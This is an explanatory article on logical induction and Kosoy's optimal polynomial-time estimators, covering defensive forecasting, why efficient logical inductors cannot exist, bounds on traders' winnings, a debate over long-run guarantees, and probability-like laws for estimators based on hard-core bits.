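The search for prices does not use proofs, and the deductive process affects only the traders' budgets. When it releases a theorem, the theorem is true in every remaining plausible world, so anyone who bought it gets back the part of their budget that was at risk, and anyone who sold it has definitely lost. The algorithm also does not need to know what the sentences mean. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, it receives only a stream of messages from a theorem prover, like "sentence 8,517 is false" or "sentence 92,305 or sentence 19,666 is true".

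In 2005, before logical induction, Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer published the idea of choosing forecasts to defeat a continuous opponent, which they called defensive forecasting. In their basic game, a sceptic bets against a forecaster's probability for a single event. The forecaster knows the sceptic's betting rule in advance, and the bet varies continuously with the probability. The forecaster picks a probability at which the sceptic bets nothing or, if there is none, picks 0 or 1, so the sceptic's capital never grows. If the sceptic's rule would make money from badly calibrated forecasts, the forecasts have to be well calibrated.

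The example with two traders is a case of defensive forecasting. Logical induction extends the method to many related sentences at once, an endless list of opponents, and bets that may stay open for a very long time or forever. In their survey of earlier work, Garrabrant and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock as a model for their use of prediction markets, but do not mention defensive forecasting.

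### The cost of the search

Garrabrant and colleagues chose their definitions for clarity rather than speed. They give no running time for the algorithm, because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions, and they do not specify that order. But they call it "abysmal" and say that logical inductors are not meant for practical use.

To see why, suppose the combined trader's order for some day involves 20 sentences. If the algorithm tries only prices in whole cents, there are 101²⁰, or about 10⁴⁰, possible price lists. For each list, it may have to check about a million ways of making the 20 sentences true or false. Whole cents are also far too coarse, because by day 20 the combined trader is allowed to gain at most about a ten-thousandth of a cent.

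A better search might find the prices much faster, but a short argument shows that no logical inductor for arithmetic can run in polynomial time.

### Why the reasoner must be slower than its opponents

Suppose that somebody has a market whose day-n prices take only polynomial time to compute. For each day n, let χₙ be that day's version of the earlier sentence χ, meaning "the price of χₙ on day n is below 50 cents". A trader can proceed as follows:

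1. On day n, it runs the reasoner's own program to find the price of χₙ that day. By assumption this takes polynomial time, so an efficient trader can do it.
2. If the price is below 50 cents, χₙ is true, and the trader buys one share. If the price is 50 cents or more, χₙ is false, and the trader sells one share.
3. It waits until the deductive process has settled χₙ, and then does the same with the sentence for the current day.

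This trader gains at least 50 cents on every trade, like the abrupt trader that the continuity rule excludes. While the trader waits, χₙ has the wrong truth value in some plausible worlds, but the trade can lose at most 50 cents in those worlds. The trader never has more than one bet open, so its losses are bounded while its gains grow without limit, and it exploits the market.

This trader satisfies the rule that orders must be continuous functions of the prices. It computes the price itself before writing its order, so the order is just a fixed number, one share bought or one share sold, and a fixed number is a continuous function of the prices. The argument assumes that the axioms are strong enough to describe computations and that the deductive process eventually settles every χₙ, as it does in the standard example of Peano arithmetic.

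A genuine logical inductor avoids this because its prices take too long to compute, so the trader can only put the price into its order as an unknown quantity, and the order has to vary continuously with it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a general result about such sentences. For example, if the sentence for day n is "my price today is below 80 cents", a logical inductor's price for it approaches 80 cents as n grows. The price ends up so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell whether it is above or below. The proportion of these sentences that are true keeps returning to about 80%, so the price is also a reasonable forecast.

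The same argument applies to other time limits. If a reasoner computes its prices in n³ steps, a trader with somewhat more than n³ steps can copy the computation and exploit the reasoner. A reasoner can therefore be safe only from traders too slow to simulate it. No efficient reasoner can meet the criterion, which limits how useful it is for studying realistic reasoners. An optimal polynomial-time estimator, by contrast, is efficient by definition.

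### No computable deadline

Garrabrant and colleagues expect that the more time a logical inductor spends on each day's prices, the fewer days those prices will take to become accurate, but they leave the form of this trade-off as an open question. They prove that, for any logical inductor, no single program can give an upper bound on the number of days needed for every theorem.

In their proof, they suppose that a program, given a sentence φ and a margin, could name a deadline after which the price of φ stays within that margin of $1 if φ is a theorem. One could then find out whether φ is a theorem by running two searches side by side, one for a proof of φ and the other for a margin and a day after its deadline on which the price of φ is still outside that margin.

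If φ is a theorem, the search for a proof succeeds and the second search never does. If φ is not a theorem, its price approaches a limit below $1, for the same reason that the price of an irrefutable sentence stays above zero. The price then misses the deadline for some margin, so the second search succeeds. Running both searches would therefore decide, for any sentence, whether the axioms prove it. No program can do that for arithmetic, so no program can compute the deadlines.

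### A cap on each trader's winnings

In an online discussion of logical induction, Kosoy gave a stronger guarantee for forecasters built like the algorithm above, one that holds on every day, not just in the long run. If a trader has prior weight w and its net loss up to some day has never exceeded b dollars in any plausible world, then its winnings up to that day are at most C/w, where C is a constant that depends on b.

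The reasoning is the same as for the combined trader. Let the budgets be c = $1, $2, $3 and so on, with weights 2^(−c). All the trader's copies with budgets above b place its orders unchanged, and their total weight is w × 2^(−b). The other copies can lose at most $2 between them, and if the prices are exact fixed points, the combined trader never gains anything. If the trader has won V dollars, then

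w × 2^(−b) × V ≤ 2, so V ≤ 2^(b+1)/w.

For b = 1, the cap is 4/w. A trader with a weight of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, can win at most about $4.2 million. The published algorithm's approximate prices allow the combined trader to gain up to $1 in total, which raises the cap to 6/w by the same calculation.

With these budget weights, the cap doubles for every extra dollar a trader risks. For b = 10, it is 2,048/w. Kosoy's result also allows other weights, as long as the average budget is finite. For example, if the weights are proportional to 1/c³, the cap for b = 10 is only about 364/w.

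The cap limits how many times the earlier trader can buy a theorem for less than 95 cents. The trader buys one theorem at a time, gains at least 5 cents on each, and its losses stay below $1, so with a weight of 2⁻²⁰ it can make at most about 84 million purchases.

Kosoy compares the result to a limit on the number of mistakes rather than on the time until they stop. The difference is very large when proofs take a long time. Suppose that the deductive process releases the nth theorem on day 2ⁿ. The trader buys a theorem on day 1, gets its money back on day 2, and can make its next purchases on days 2, 4, 16 and 65,536. It must then wait until day 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits. Garrabrant and colleagues note that they designed this trader to keep the proof simple and that a cleverer trader would profit faster. Even so, a cap of 84 million purchases gives no useful limit on when the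 prices on this list will become accurate.

This is also why the cap doesn't contradict the result about deadlines. Although one can calculate how much a trader may win, there is no general way to calculate how long it will have to wait for proofs. The cap also doesn't restrict when the mistakes occur, so a reasoner could make a few of them early and the rest after a very long run of good prices.

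A weight of 2⁻²⁰ is also high. Kosoy suggested giving each trader a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length of its program in bits, so that simpler strategies count for more. At eight bits per character, a 20-bit program would be less than three characters long. A 100-character program would have a weight of 2⁻⁸⁰⁰, and the cap on its winnings would have 242 digits.

### Is a guarantee about the long run worth having?

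Kosoy gave this bound in reply to a critic named Rob, who argued that the logical induction criterion is too weak to identify good reasoning. The criterion rules out unlimited profits for any trader, but it doesn't limit how long the reasoner takes to correct the error that a trader profits from. For each trader there is some day after which its opportunity has shrunk below a given size. There need not be a single day by which this is true of all traders, because only finitely many have joined at any time.

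Rob imagined changing the algorithm so that it stops adding traders after some number too large for anyone to reach. The market would no longer satisfy the criterion, and the theorems that rely on the full list of traders would not apply, but nobody would ever see a different price. Rob argued that if the algorithm gives good prices within a human lifetime, the reason must be something other than the criterion.

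Rob also compared two ways of finding a number at which a function equals zero. Newton's method uses the function's slope to improve each guess. The other method tries every fraction in an arbitrary order. Under suitable conditions both get as close to the answer as one likes, but only Newton's method is useful, so proving that a method eventually gets close does not show that it is useful.

Kosoy replied that much of theoretical computer science consists of results about the long run. Logical induction was meant to show that a reasoner with certain properties is possible, which was not obvious beforehand, whereas a search through all fractions trivially gets close to the answer. Kosoy also thought that trying all fractions was contrived in a way that combining traders is not.

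Kosoy's other main argument was that no learner can be guaranteed to learn every pattern by a single deadline. If two hypotheses make the same predictions until some late date, no learner can tell before then which is right. The speed of ordinary Bayesian learning likewise depends on the prior probability of the correct hypothesis.

Another of Kosoy's examples was structural risk minimisation, a method for deciding how complicated a model to fit to data. Someone fitting a curve might try straight lines, then quadratics, then cubics and so on, accepting a more complicated type only if it improves the fit enough to justify the added complexity. If the true curve is very complicated, the method may need an enormous amount of data to find it. The method works well in practice because many real curves are fairly smooth.

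Kosoy is right that no reasoner can have dealt with every trader by a fixed date, because for any day N there is an efficient trader that does nothing until day N and then starts trading. This does not answer the complaint that the criterion discards information. Theorems about Bayesian learning and structural risk minimisation usually quantify how much worse a learner does when the right answer has low prior probability or high complexity. The logical induction criterion contains no prior weights, which appear only in the algorithm and in Kosoy's cap on winnings.

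The two also disagreed about what the order of the traders means. Rob pointed out that structural risk minimisation starts with simple models for a mathematical reason, since the error it is meant to limit depends on a measure of complexity. The published algorithm lists traders in an arbitrary order, and an unlucky order could fill the early places with useless strategies. Kosoy answered that the order of models is also chosen beforehand and reflects what one expects to find, and that the algorithm could list traders by program length.

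By the end of the exchange, they agreed on much. Kosoy accepted that the criterion is in one sense too weak by itself, but saw it as a necessary step toward stronger results. Rob thought that a version of the algorithm with a well-chosen order might work, but that the criterion would do little to explain why it did.

Another commenter objected to Kosoy's comparison with the rest of computer science. An algorithm that takes n¹² steps is too slow to use, but it is encouraging because faster ones often follow. The commenter did not think logical induction gives similar grounds for hope. Since no program can compute how long to wait for accurate prices, a faster way of computing each day's prices might still need far too many days. The results about anticipating theorems do not help, because they too guarantee only that a pattern will hold eventually.

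Kosoy replied that forecasting was a more interesting use of the method than formal logic. The algorithm allows this. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that if its sentences described the bits of a webcam picture, it would learn to predict the video. If the answer to each forecast arrives the next day, a trader no longer has to wait for proofs, and the cap on its winnings becomes a cap on the number of days with bad prices. For a trader with a weight of 2⁻²⁰ that gains 5 cents a day, that cap is about 84 million days, or 230,000 years. Forecasting therefore removes the unknown delays, but the usefulness of the guarantee still depends on the prior weights.

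### Changing the prices on finitely many days

A theorem in the original paper supports Rob's view of the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. For example, a logical inductor remains one if every price on day 23 is changed to zero.

To see why, suppose a trader exploits the altered market and the last altered day is day 23. Another trader can imitate it in the original market by doing nothing until day 24 and then placing the same orders. If an order depends on a price from one of the altered days, the imitator uses the altered price, which it keeps in a table. In the published algorithm's market, each day's list contains only finitely many prices above zero, so the table is finite if the same is true of the altered lists. The two traders' net values can differ only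 by the fixed amount the first trader gained or lost in the first 23 days, so if one has bounded losses and unbounded gains, so does the other.

One benefit is that a logical inductor will recover even if, on some day, it gives a true sentence a price of zero or is certain of something the axioms don't imply. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a reasoner that suddenly becomes certain that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the first four. A Bayesian reasoner who gives a claim a probability of zero, by contrast, can never raise it by updating on evidence.

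But the number of altered days can be as large as one likes. If the first 10¹⁰⁰ days of prices were replaced with zeros, the market would still meet the criterion. A market that copied a logical inductor for 10¹⁰⁰ days and then never changed its prices again would fail it. So no finite record of prices can show whether a market is a logical inductor, and a user who knows that it is one can infer nothing from that about the price of any particular sentence on any particular day.

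Kosoy's bound can fail after such changes. Suppose that a trader with a weight of 1/2 makes only one trade, buying a million shares of "1+1=2" on day 23. If someone has set that day's prices to zero, the trader pays nothing, risks nothing and makes $1 million once the deductive process has released the sentence. With b = 1, the bound would have limited its winnings to $8. The altered market still satisfies the criterion but violates the bound, so the bound can rule out errors on particular days that the criterion allows.

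## What is an optimal polynomial-time estimator, and does it behave like a probability?

No logical inductor for arithmetic is efficient. Kosoy instead requires both the estimator and its rivals to run in polynomial time. Alexander Appel joined as co-author for a 2019 revision, which contains the results described here.

### Questions that a bet can settle

A logical inductor gives a price to every sentence of a formal language. Kosoy doubts that every sentence has a meaningful probability, and compares three example sentences. The first is "7614829 is prime". A bet on this sentence is easy to settle, because anyone can say in advance how long a direct test will take.

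The second is "there are no odd perfect numbers". A perfect number equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3 does, and when Kosoy wrote, nobody had found an odd one or proved that none exists. A search will eventually find an odd perfect number if there is one, though perhaps only after a very long time, but no search can confirm that there are none. A proof might, but anyone who accepts it as settling the bet must be completely certain that its axioms are consistent.

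The third is the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. The usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it, so nobody could pay out on the bet. Squared error compares an estimate with the true answer, and here there is no agreed way to find that answer.

A contest over a single question would be pointless, even if the question has a clear answer, because one of the two programs "always answer 0" and "always answer 1" gets it exactly right and takes almost no time. The contest becomes interesting only when the same program has to answer many questions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper*, a short introduction to the theory, stresses that an optimal estimator assigns probabilities to a whole family of questions at once and never to an isolated one.

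### The definition

A distributional problem consists of a function f with bounded values and, for each size k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, a probability distribution over inputs. For example, the inputs of size k could be products of two random k-digit primes, and f(x) could be 1 if the second-last digit of the smaller prime is odd and 0 otherwise. An estimator P receives k and an input x, and has to output a number in time polynomial in k. It is optimal if, for every other efficient algorithm Q, there is a negligible function ε such that

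E[(P − f)²] ≤ E[(Q − f)²] + ε(k)

for every k. The averages are over inputs drawn from the distribution for size k, and over any coin flips the algorithms make. If f takes only the values 0 and 1, one can read P's output as a probability, and otherwise as an expected value.

This definition is modeled on ordinary expected value. Suppose someone rolls a die and reveals only whether the result is odd or even. The expected result is 3 if it is odd and 4 if it is even. Among all rules that use only this information, guessing these expected values gives the smallest average squared error, 8/3. Kosoy replaces the limit on information with a limit on computation. The estimator receives the whole input, which may well determine the answer, but must compute its estimate in polynomial time.

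Computer scientists who study how hard problems are on average usually ask for an efficient algorithm that is right on all but a negligible share of inputs. Any such algorithm is also an optimal estimator, because its error is negligible. But an estimator can be optimal and still have a large error, provided that every other efficient estimator has a large error too.

The definition needs the term ε because a rival can always store the answers to finitely many questions in its program. With this term, the definition guarantees nothing about accuracy at any particular size. An optimal estimator would still be optimal if it were changed to answer 0 to every question up to size 10¹⁰⁰. The logical induction criterion has the same weakness, since changing the prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether it is met.

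In the general theory, ε can be negligible or come from another class of shrinking functions, such as those that are at most a constant times 1/k. The theorems about when optimal estimators exist use a more permissive class and a second parameter for the available computing time.

### Errors that no efficient test can predict

There is another way to say that an estimator has no room for improvement, and most of the theory relies on it. Call any efficient algorithm S with bounded output a test. It may look at the input and at P's estimate. The orthogonality condition requires that

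|E[(P − f) × S]|

be negligible, or as small as the chosen class of errors demands, for every test S. If a test could tell, even slightly, where P is too high and where it is too low, this average would be noticeably different from zero. Kosoy describes the condition as a game against an adversary who sees each estimate and tries to predict the direction of the error, which makes the test look rather like a trader.

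The name comes from geometry. The nearest point on a plane to a point above it lies directly below that point, so the line joining the two is at right angles to every direction in the plane. In the analogy, functions are points, and two functions f and g are at right angles when E[f × g] = 0. The efficient algorithms correspond to the plane, P to the point on it nearest to f, and P − f to the line joining them.

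The earlier licence plate example shows how a test can expose a bad estimator. Suppose that P answers 24% for every number near 7614829 that is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Let S be 1 if 7 divides the number and 0 otherwise. One in seven of these numbers is a multiple of 7, and on those P is too high by 0.24, so E[(P − f) × S] is about 0.034. Subtracting 0.24 from P wherever S is 1 corrects this error and reduces the average squared error from 0.181 to 0.173.

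Efficient algorithms can test whether a number is prime, so optimal estimates under the actual definition are all close to 0 or 1. To keep the uncertainty, Kosoy suggests restricting the estimators further, for instance to calculations that many processors can finish very quickly in parallel.

An estimator that satisfies the orthogonality condition is optimal. To see why, take any efficient rival Q, write Q − f as (Q − P) + (P − f), and expand the square:

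E[(Q − f)²] = E[(Q − P)²] + 2E[(Q − P)(P − f)] + E[(P − f)²].

The first term on the right is never negative, so dropping it and rearranging gives

E[(P − f)²] ≤ E[(Q − f)²] + 2E[(P − f)(P − Q)].

Since P and Q are both efficient, P − Q is a test, and the orthogonality condition makes the last term small. If Q sometimes gives enormous answers, we can first cut them off at the largest and smallest values of f, which never increases Q's error. Q can therefore beat P only by a small amount.

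The converse generalises the correction for multiples of 7. Suppose that P is optimal and that S is a test with values between −1 and 1. Consider the rival P − tS, where t is a small number. Optimality means that

E[(P − f)²] ≤ E[(P − tS − f)²] + ε,

and expanding the right side gives

2t × E[(P − f)S] ≤ t² × E[S²] + ε ≤ t² + ε.

With t = √ε, this becomes E[(P − f)S] ≤ √ε. With t = −√ε, the same steps give E[(P − f)S] ≥ −√ε. So optimality implies the orthogonality condition, but with √ε in place of ε. For example, if no rival can reduce P's squared error by more than one millionth, a test may still have a correlation of one thousandth with P's errors.

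This loss doesn't matter when ε is negligible, because the square root of a negligible function is also negligible, but it does for slower rates such as 1/k, since 1/√k shrinks much more slowly. In the general theorem, the rival also needs the sign and approximate size of t. Kosoy supplies these as advice, a short string that depends only on the size parameters. A few bits are enough because the size of t can be rounded to a power of two, and even an exponent of −1,000 takes only about ten bits to write.

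### A bit that is certain in principle and has a probability of one half

Proving that an estimator is optimal means proving that no efficient algorithm does better, which is usually beyond anyone's ability. Kosoy's main worked example gets around this by relying on an assumption from cryptography.

A one-way function g is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Given g(x) for a random x, every efficient algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding x. Multiplying two large primes is a familiar candidate, since reversing it means factoring the product. Suppose g is also one-to-one, so no two inputs give the same output.

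Now suppose x and y are random k-bit strings. The estimator sees g(x) and y, but not x. It must estimate a bit b, which is 1 if the number of positions where x and y both have a 1 is odd, and 0 otherwise. For example, if x is 1011 and y is 0110, both have a 1 only in the third position, so b is 1.

The estimator's input determines b, because g(x) determines x. By the ordinary laws of probability, the probability that b = 1 given that input is therefore 0 or 1. But an efficient algorithm that could always find b from g(x) and y would make g easy to reverse, because running it with y = 1000…, then 0100…, and so on would reveal x one bit at a time. Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved the much stronger result that no efficient algorithm can guess b correctly noticeably more than half the time. Cryptographers call b a hard-core bit of g.

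The constant estimate 1/2 is therefore optimal. Its squared error is exactly 1/4 on every input. Suppose another efficient estimator had an average squared error of 0.24. We could turn its estimates into guesses by answering 1 with probability q whenever the estimate is q. Each guess would be wrong with probability |q − b|, and the average of a quantity is never more than the square root of its average square, so the guesses would be wrong at most √0.24, or 49%, of the time and right at least 51% of the time. In general, an efficient estimator with an average squared error of 1/4 − δ gives guesses that are right with probability at least 1/2 + δ. If δ is not negligible, this contradicts Goldreich and Levin's theorem.

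The example also shows that the probability depends on how someone presents the question. If the estimator receives x instead of g(x), it can compute b immediately, and the optimal estimates are 0 and 1. Replacing x with g(x) changes no answers, and it counts as a valid translation of the easy problem into the hard one in the usual theory of average-case complexity. But someone who used this translation to answer the easy problem would estimate 1/2 for bits they could have computed from x. Kosoy shows that estimates do carry over if the translation is also reversible in a weak sense, which means that, given a typical translated question, one can generate random originals that it could have come from. Here that would require recovering x from g(x).

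Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. They cannot exist if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, because it is easy to check whether a proposed input to g produces a given output. On December 3, 2026, Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* still listed the P versus NP question as unsolved. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of a related result, VP ≠ VNP, on November 23. This result concerns calculations made of additions and multiplications, and complexity theorists had long regarded it as a warm-up for P ≠ NP.

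Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not be enough for the example. It would show that some problems are hard on some inputs, but a one-way function has to be hard to reverse on almost all random inputs. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) treats how often hard problems are hard as a separate research question. The definition of an optimal estimator does not depend on whether one-way functions exist, but the claim that 1/2 is the right probability for b does.

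### Calibration

An estimate of 1/2 for a random-looking bit is unsurprising. To justify calling the estimates probabilities in general, Kosoy proves that they obey versions of the usual laws of probability.

Take all the questions to which P gives an estimate between 70% and 80%, and suppose that they make up a share α of the questions of size k. The proportion of them for which the answer is yes must then lie between 70% and 80%, give or take

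√(ε/α).

The proof again works by improving the estimator. If the estimates in this group were too high by δ on average, subtracting δ from each would reduce the squared error over all questions by αδ². Since P is optimal, αδ² can be at most about ε. The subtraction requires the value of δ, so the theorem assumes that algorithms may receive enough advice to encode δ to the needed precision.

Suppose ε is 0.0001. If a quarter of all questions are in the group, the margin is 2 percentage points, and the true proportion lies between 68% and 82%. If only 1% of questions are in the group, the margin is 10 points. The bound is useless for a group whose share shrinks as fast as ε.

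The same argument applies to any group of questions that an efficient algorithm can pick out. Given enough advice, P remains optimal when the questions come only from that group, although the margin ε grows in inverse proportion to the group's size. An estimator that is optimal for random whole numbers is therefore optimal for those ending in 7, with a margin ten times as large. Kosoy presents this as robustness to a change in the distribution of questions, but it covers only changes that an efficient algorithm could make. If someone who knew the hard-core bits asked only about the ones equal to 1, the estimate 1/2 would be wrong every time and always answering 1 would be perfect.

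Unlike an ordinary probability of 0, an estimate of 0 does not mean that the answer is certainly no. If the answer is yes for only one input in 2ᵏ, "always answer 0" is optimal, since its squared error is 2⁻ᵏ. A logarithmic penalty would assign an infinite loss to a false certainty, but Kosoy did not adopt it because it creates other difficulties. An optimal estimator can also give answers below 0 or above 1, but rounding these to 0 or 1 does not make it worse.

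### Sums

If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one of them does is the sum of their probabilities. For estimators, let A and B be sets of inputs with no member in common, and let f_A(x) be 1 if x is in A and 0 otherwise, and likewise for f_B. If P_A and P_B satisfy the orthogonality condition for these functions, then P_A + P_B satisfies it for "x is in A or B", because for any test S

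E[(P_A + P_B − f_A − f_B)S] = E[(P_A − f_A)S] + E[(P_B − f_B)S],

and both terms on the right are small. This is where the condition is more convenient than the original definition, which has no such one-line proof. An estimator known only to be optimal has to go through the previous conversion first, and pays for it with the square root.

The result prevents the simplest Dutch book. Let B contain every input that is not in A. One of the two functions is then always 1, so P_A + P_B has to estimate the constant 1. Taking P_A + P_B − 1 itself as the test shows that

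E[(P_A + P_B − 1)²]

is small. If both estimators answered 40% on a share s of the questions, this average would be at least 0.04s, so s has to shrink toward zero. A logical inductor comes to price a sentence and its negation at about $1 because a trader would otherwise exploit the difference. Here, two separately built programs have to agree because otherwise a test could predict the errors of at least one of them.

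The law holds only on average over the questions of a given size. On a few individual questions, both estimators may output 40%, or both may output 90%.

### Products

The probability that two independent events both happen is the product of their probabilities. It isn't obvious what independence means for facts that are already certain in principle. Informally, Kosoy counts two questions as independent if learning the answer to one gives an efficient algorithm no useful information about the other.

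The paper does not define this for every case, but it proves the product law for some cases. In the simplest, we draw two inputs x₁ and x₂ separately and estimate the product f₁(x₁) × f₂(x₂). If P₁ and P₂ satisfy the orthogonality condition for f₁ and f₂, then P₁ × P₂ satisfies it for the product, provided we can efficiently generate random inputs x₁, and random inputs x₂ together with their correct answers f₂(x₂).

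The reason for this condition appears when one splits the error into two parts:

P₁P₂ − f₁f₂ = P₁(P₂ − f₂) + (P₁ − f₁)f₂.

We multiply both sides by a test S and take the average. The first part is small because P₁ × S is an efficient test of P₂. We could handle the second part the same way by using f₂ × S as a test of P₁, but f₂ may be far too hard to compute. The test can avoid computing f₂ by generating its own question x₂ together with the answer.

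Hard-core bits meet this condition because anyone can choose x and y first and then compute both g(x) and b, even though nobody can efficiently find b from g(x) and y. Kosoy compares this to an exam whose examiner knows the answers despite having no more computing power than the examinee. For two separately drawn hard-core bits, the optimal estimate that both are 1 is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. By the law for sums, the estimate that at least one is 1 is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4.

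The law fails, as it should, if the two questions are about the same bit. The optimal estimate for "b is 1, and b is 1" is 1/2, not 1/4. The theorem doesn't apply because nobody can generate the second question's answer once the first question has fixed the input.

Products also explain how combining many fairly predictable bits can give an almost unpredictable one. Suppose 20 independent questions each have a one-bit answer, the best efficient estimate for each is a 10% chance that the bit is 1, and we want to know whether the number of 1s is odd. For each bit b, the sign 1 − 2b is +1 if b is 0 and −1 if b is 1, so its optimal estimate is 0.8. The product of the 20 signs is −1 exactly when the number of 1s is odd, and its estimate is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012. The chance of an odd number is then about 49.4%. Complexity theorists have known a result of this kind, Yao's XOR lemma, for decades,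 and Kosoy suggests reading it as a statement about probabilities for reasoners with limited computing power.

### Conditional probabilities

Textbooks define the probability of A given B as the probability of "A and B" divided by the probability of B. Someone who thinks of probabilities as degrees of belief might prefer to define it directly, as the right estimate for A once one knows that B is true. Both definitions make sense for optimal estimators. One can divide an estimate for "A and B" by an estimate for B, or look for an optimal estimator for A when all inputs come from B.

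Kosoy proves that they agree. If the estimators for "A and B" and for B satisfy the orthogonality condition, their ratio satisfies it for inputs drawn from B. (If the ratio falls outside the possible range of answers, or the estimate for B is zero, one uses the nearest possible answer or a fixed limit.) Conversely, multiplying an estimator for B by one for A given B gives an estimator for "A and B". For the two hard-core bits, the estimate that the first bit is 1, given that at least one is, comes to 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3.

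Conditioning increases the permitted error. If B is true for one input in a thousand, the permitted error for estimates given B is a thousand times as large. The theorem therefore guarantees little about conditions that become very rare as k grows, because few of the inputs used to judge the original estimators satisfy them.

### How far two optimal estimators can disagree

If two optimal estimators could give very different answers to the same questions, it would make no sense to speak of the probability of anything. They cannot, at least on average. Let P and Q both satisfy the orthogonality condition for the same problem, and use P − Q as a test of each:

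E[(P − f)(P − Q)] ≈ 0 and E[(Q − f)(P − Q)] ≈ 0.

Subtracting the second from the first gives E[(P − Q)²] ≈ 0. The only other requirement is that almost all inputs have length bounded by a polynomial in k, so that the tests can read them.

Suppose this average is one in a million for some size. The two estimators can then differ by more than one percentage point on at most 1% of the questions, and by more than 50 percentage points on at most four questions in a million. The theory therefore gives a nearly unique assignment of probabilities to the whole family for a chosen distribution, but no unique probability for a particular input, because a few large disagreements remain possible.

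A second uniqueness theorem concerns "what if?" questions, which ask for an estimate of A given B. An estimator for A given B only has to perform well on inputs where B is true, but Kosoy shows that any two such estimators nearly agree on average over all inputs, including those where B is false, as long as B is hard enough to rule out. Specifically, some estimator for B must satisfy the orthogonality condition and never give an estimate below a fixed fraction of B's actual frequency. The smaller that fraction is, the more the two estimators for A given B can disagree.

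For example, suppose we want to estimate b + 3 on the condition that b = 1, where b is a hard-core bit. A program that always answers 4 is efficient, and it is correct whenever the condition is true. By the theorem, any other optimal estimator must also answer about 4 on nearly all inputs, even where b is 0 and the true value is 3. This is the sensible answer to "what would b + 3 be if b were 1?". In classical logic, once b is known to be 0, assuming b = 1 gives a contradiction, from which every answer follows.

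MIRI summarises the restriction by saying that you can condition on a falsehood only while you lack the computing power to recognise it as false. If an efficient algorithm can recognise the inputs where B is false, the estimates for B on those inputs are close to zero, and the theorem places almost no limit on how much the conditional estimates differ there. One optimal estimator might give 4 on those inputs and another 0, and both would still be optimal.

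## When do optimal estimators exist, and what does finding one cost?

Assuming one-way functions exist, cryptographers can prove that no efficient algorithm does better than estimating 1/2 for a hard-core bit, so that estimate is optimal. Most problems have no such proof, but Kosoy shows that optimal estimators exist for very broad classes of problems, without determining their estimates. One theorem covers every distributional problem, but its estimators need advice. Another gives estimators that need no advice, but it applies only when we can efficiently generate questions together with their answers, or at least with estimates of the answers that are right on average.

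### Advice that names the best program

In both theorems, the estimator receives a time limit T as well as the size k of the question. The right probability should depend on both. With more time, for example, someone could divide the licence plate number by more primes, and their estimates would move toward 0 or 1.

Among all programs of at most log₂ T bits, one has the smallest average squared error when run for T steps on random questions of size k. The estimator receives the text of that program as advice, runs it on the question for T steps, and reports the output. When T is about a million, the advice is at most 20 bits long.

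This works for any bounded function, even an uncomputable one, because the hard part is already done when the advice is written. Kosoy suggests thinking of the advice as the result of a slow computation done beforehand, which lets later answers be computed quickly. That interpretation fails for some problems, since there may be no algorithm that finds the best program.

The main difficulty in the proof is that the estimator has T steps, but an efficient rival may use T² or T³. The estimator is guaranteed to match a rival that takes T² steps only when its own limit is about T². The theorem therefore needs a sense in which going from T to T² steps usually makes little difference.

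Suppose the time limit is repeatedly squared, going from 2 to 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on. For yes-or-no questions, a program that always answers 1/2 has a squared error of 1/4. Once the time limit is long enough to run that program, all later improvements add up to at most 1/4, so at most 25 of the later squarings can reduce the error by 0.01 or more.

Kosoy chose the class of permitted errors to fit this argument. An excess error ε(k, T) is acceptable if

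Σ ε(k, T) / (T log T) ≤ M log log p(k),

where the sum runs over all T from 2 upward, M is a constant and p is a polynomial. The weights 1/(T log T) give every interval from T to T² about the same total weight, so the sum measures for how many squarings an error persists. The limit on the right grows with k because a rival's running time may also depend on k.

This requirement is weak because the excess error doesn't have to be small at any particular time limit. The 25 bad squarings could be the first 25, and the last of these leads to a time limit with about ten million digits.

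The class also doesn't distinguish between some levels of difficulty that complexity theorists treat as different. Suppose the fastest algorithm for a problem takes k^(log k) steps, which is about 10³⁰ for k = 1,000. This running time, called quasi-polynomial, grows faster than any polynomial but slower than an exponential. An estimator could be completely wrong until T reaches k^(log k), and the sum would still stay within its limit, because log log of k^(log k) is only 2 log log k. Kosoy points out that such a problem therefore counts as one of complete certainty, even though no polynomial-time algorithm solves it.

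### Searching for the program

The theorem without advice replaces the adviser with a search. It applies if an efficient sampler can draw questions from roughly the right distribution, each with an unbiased estimate of its answer. Hard-core bits meet this condition for the same reason they met the condition for the product law. Kosoy very roughly compares such problems to those whose "yes" and "no" answers both have short proofs. The sampler's random choices act as the proof, because anyone can repeat them and get the same question and answer.

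Let l be log₂ T, rounded down, and suppose that all answers lie between 0 and 1. The estimator then works as follows:

1. It draws 2l² questions with sampled answers.
2. It runs every program of at most l bits on each of these questions for T steps.
3. For each program, it averages the squared differences between the outputs and the sampled answers.
4. It runs the program with the smallest average on the question it has to answer.

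The sampled answers may be very noisy. If the right answer to a question is 0.3, the sampler may output 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. By the earlier formula for expected squared error, this noise adds 0.21 to every program's expected score, so it does not affect which program has the best one.

With a time limit of about a million steps, l is 20, so there are 800 sample questions and about 2.1 million programs. That means 1.7 billion runs of up to a million steps each. A processor that executed a billion steps per second would need about 20 days to answer one question. In general, the search takes about 4T²l² steps. This is polynomial in T only because l grows logarithmically with T. Each extra bit of program length doubles the number of programs, but l increases by one bit only when the time limit doubles.

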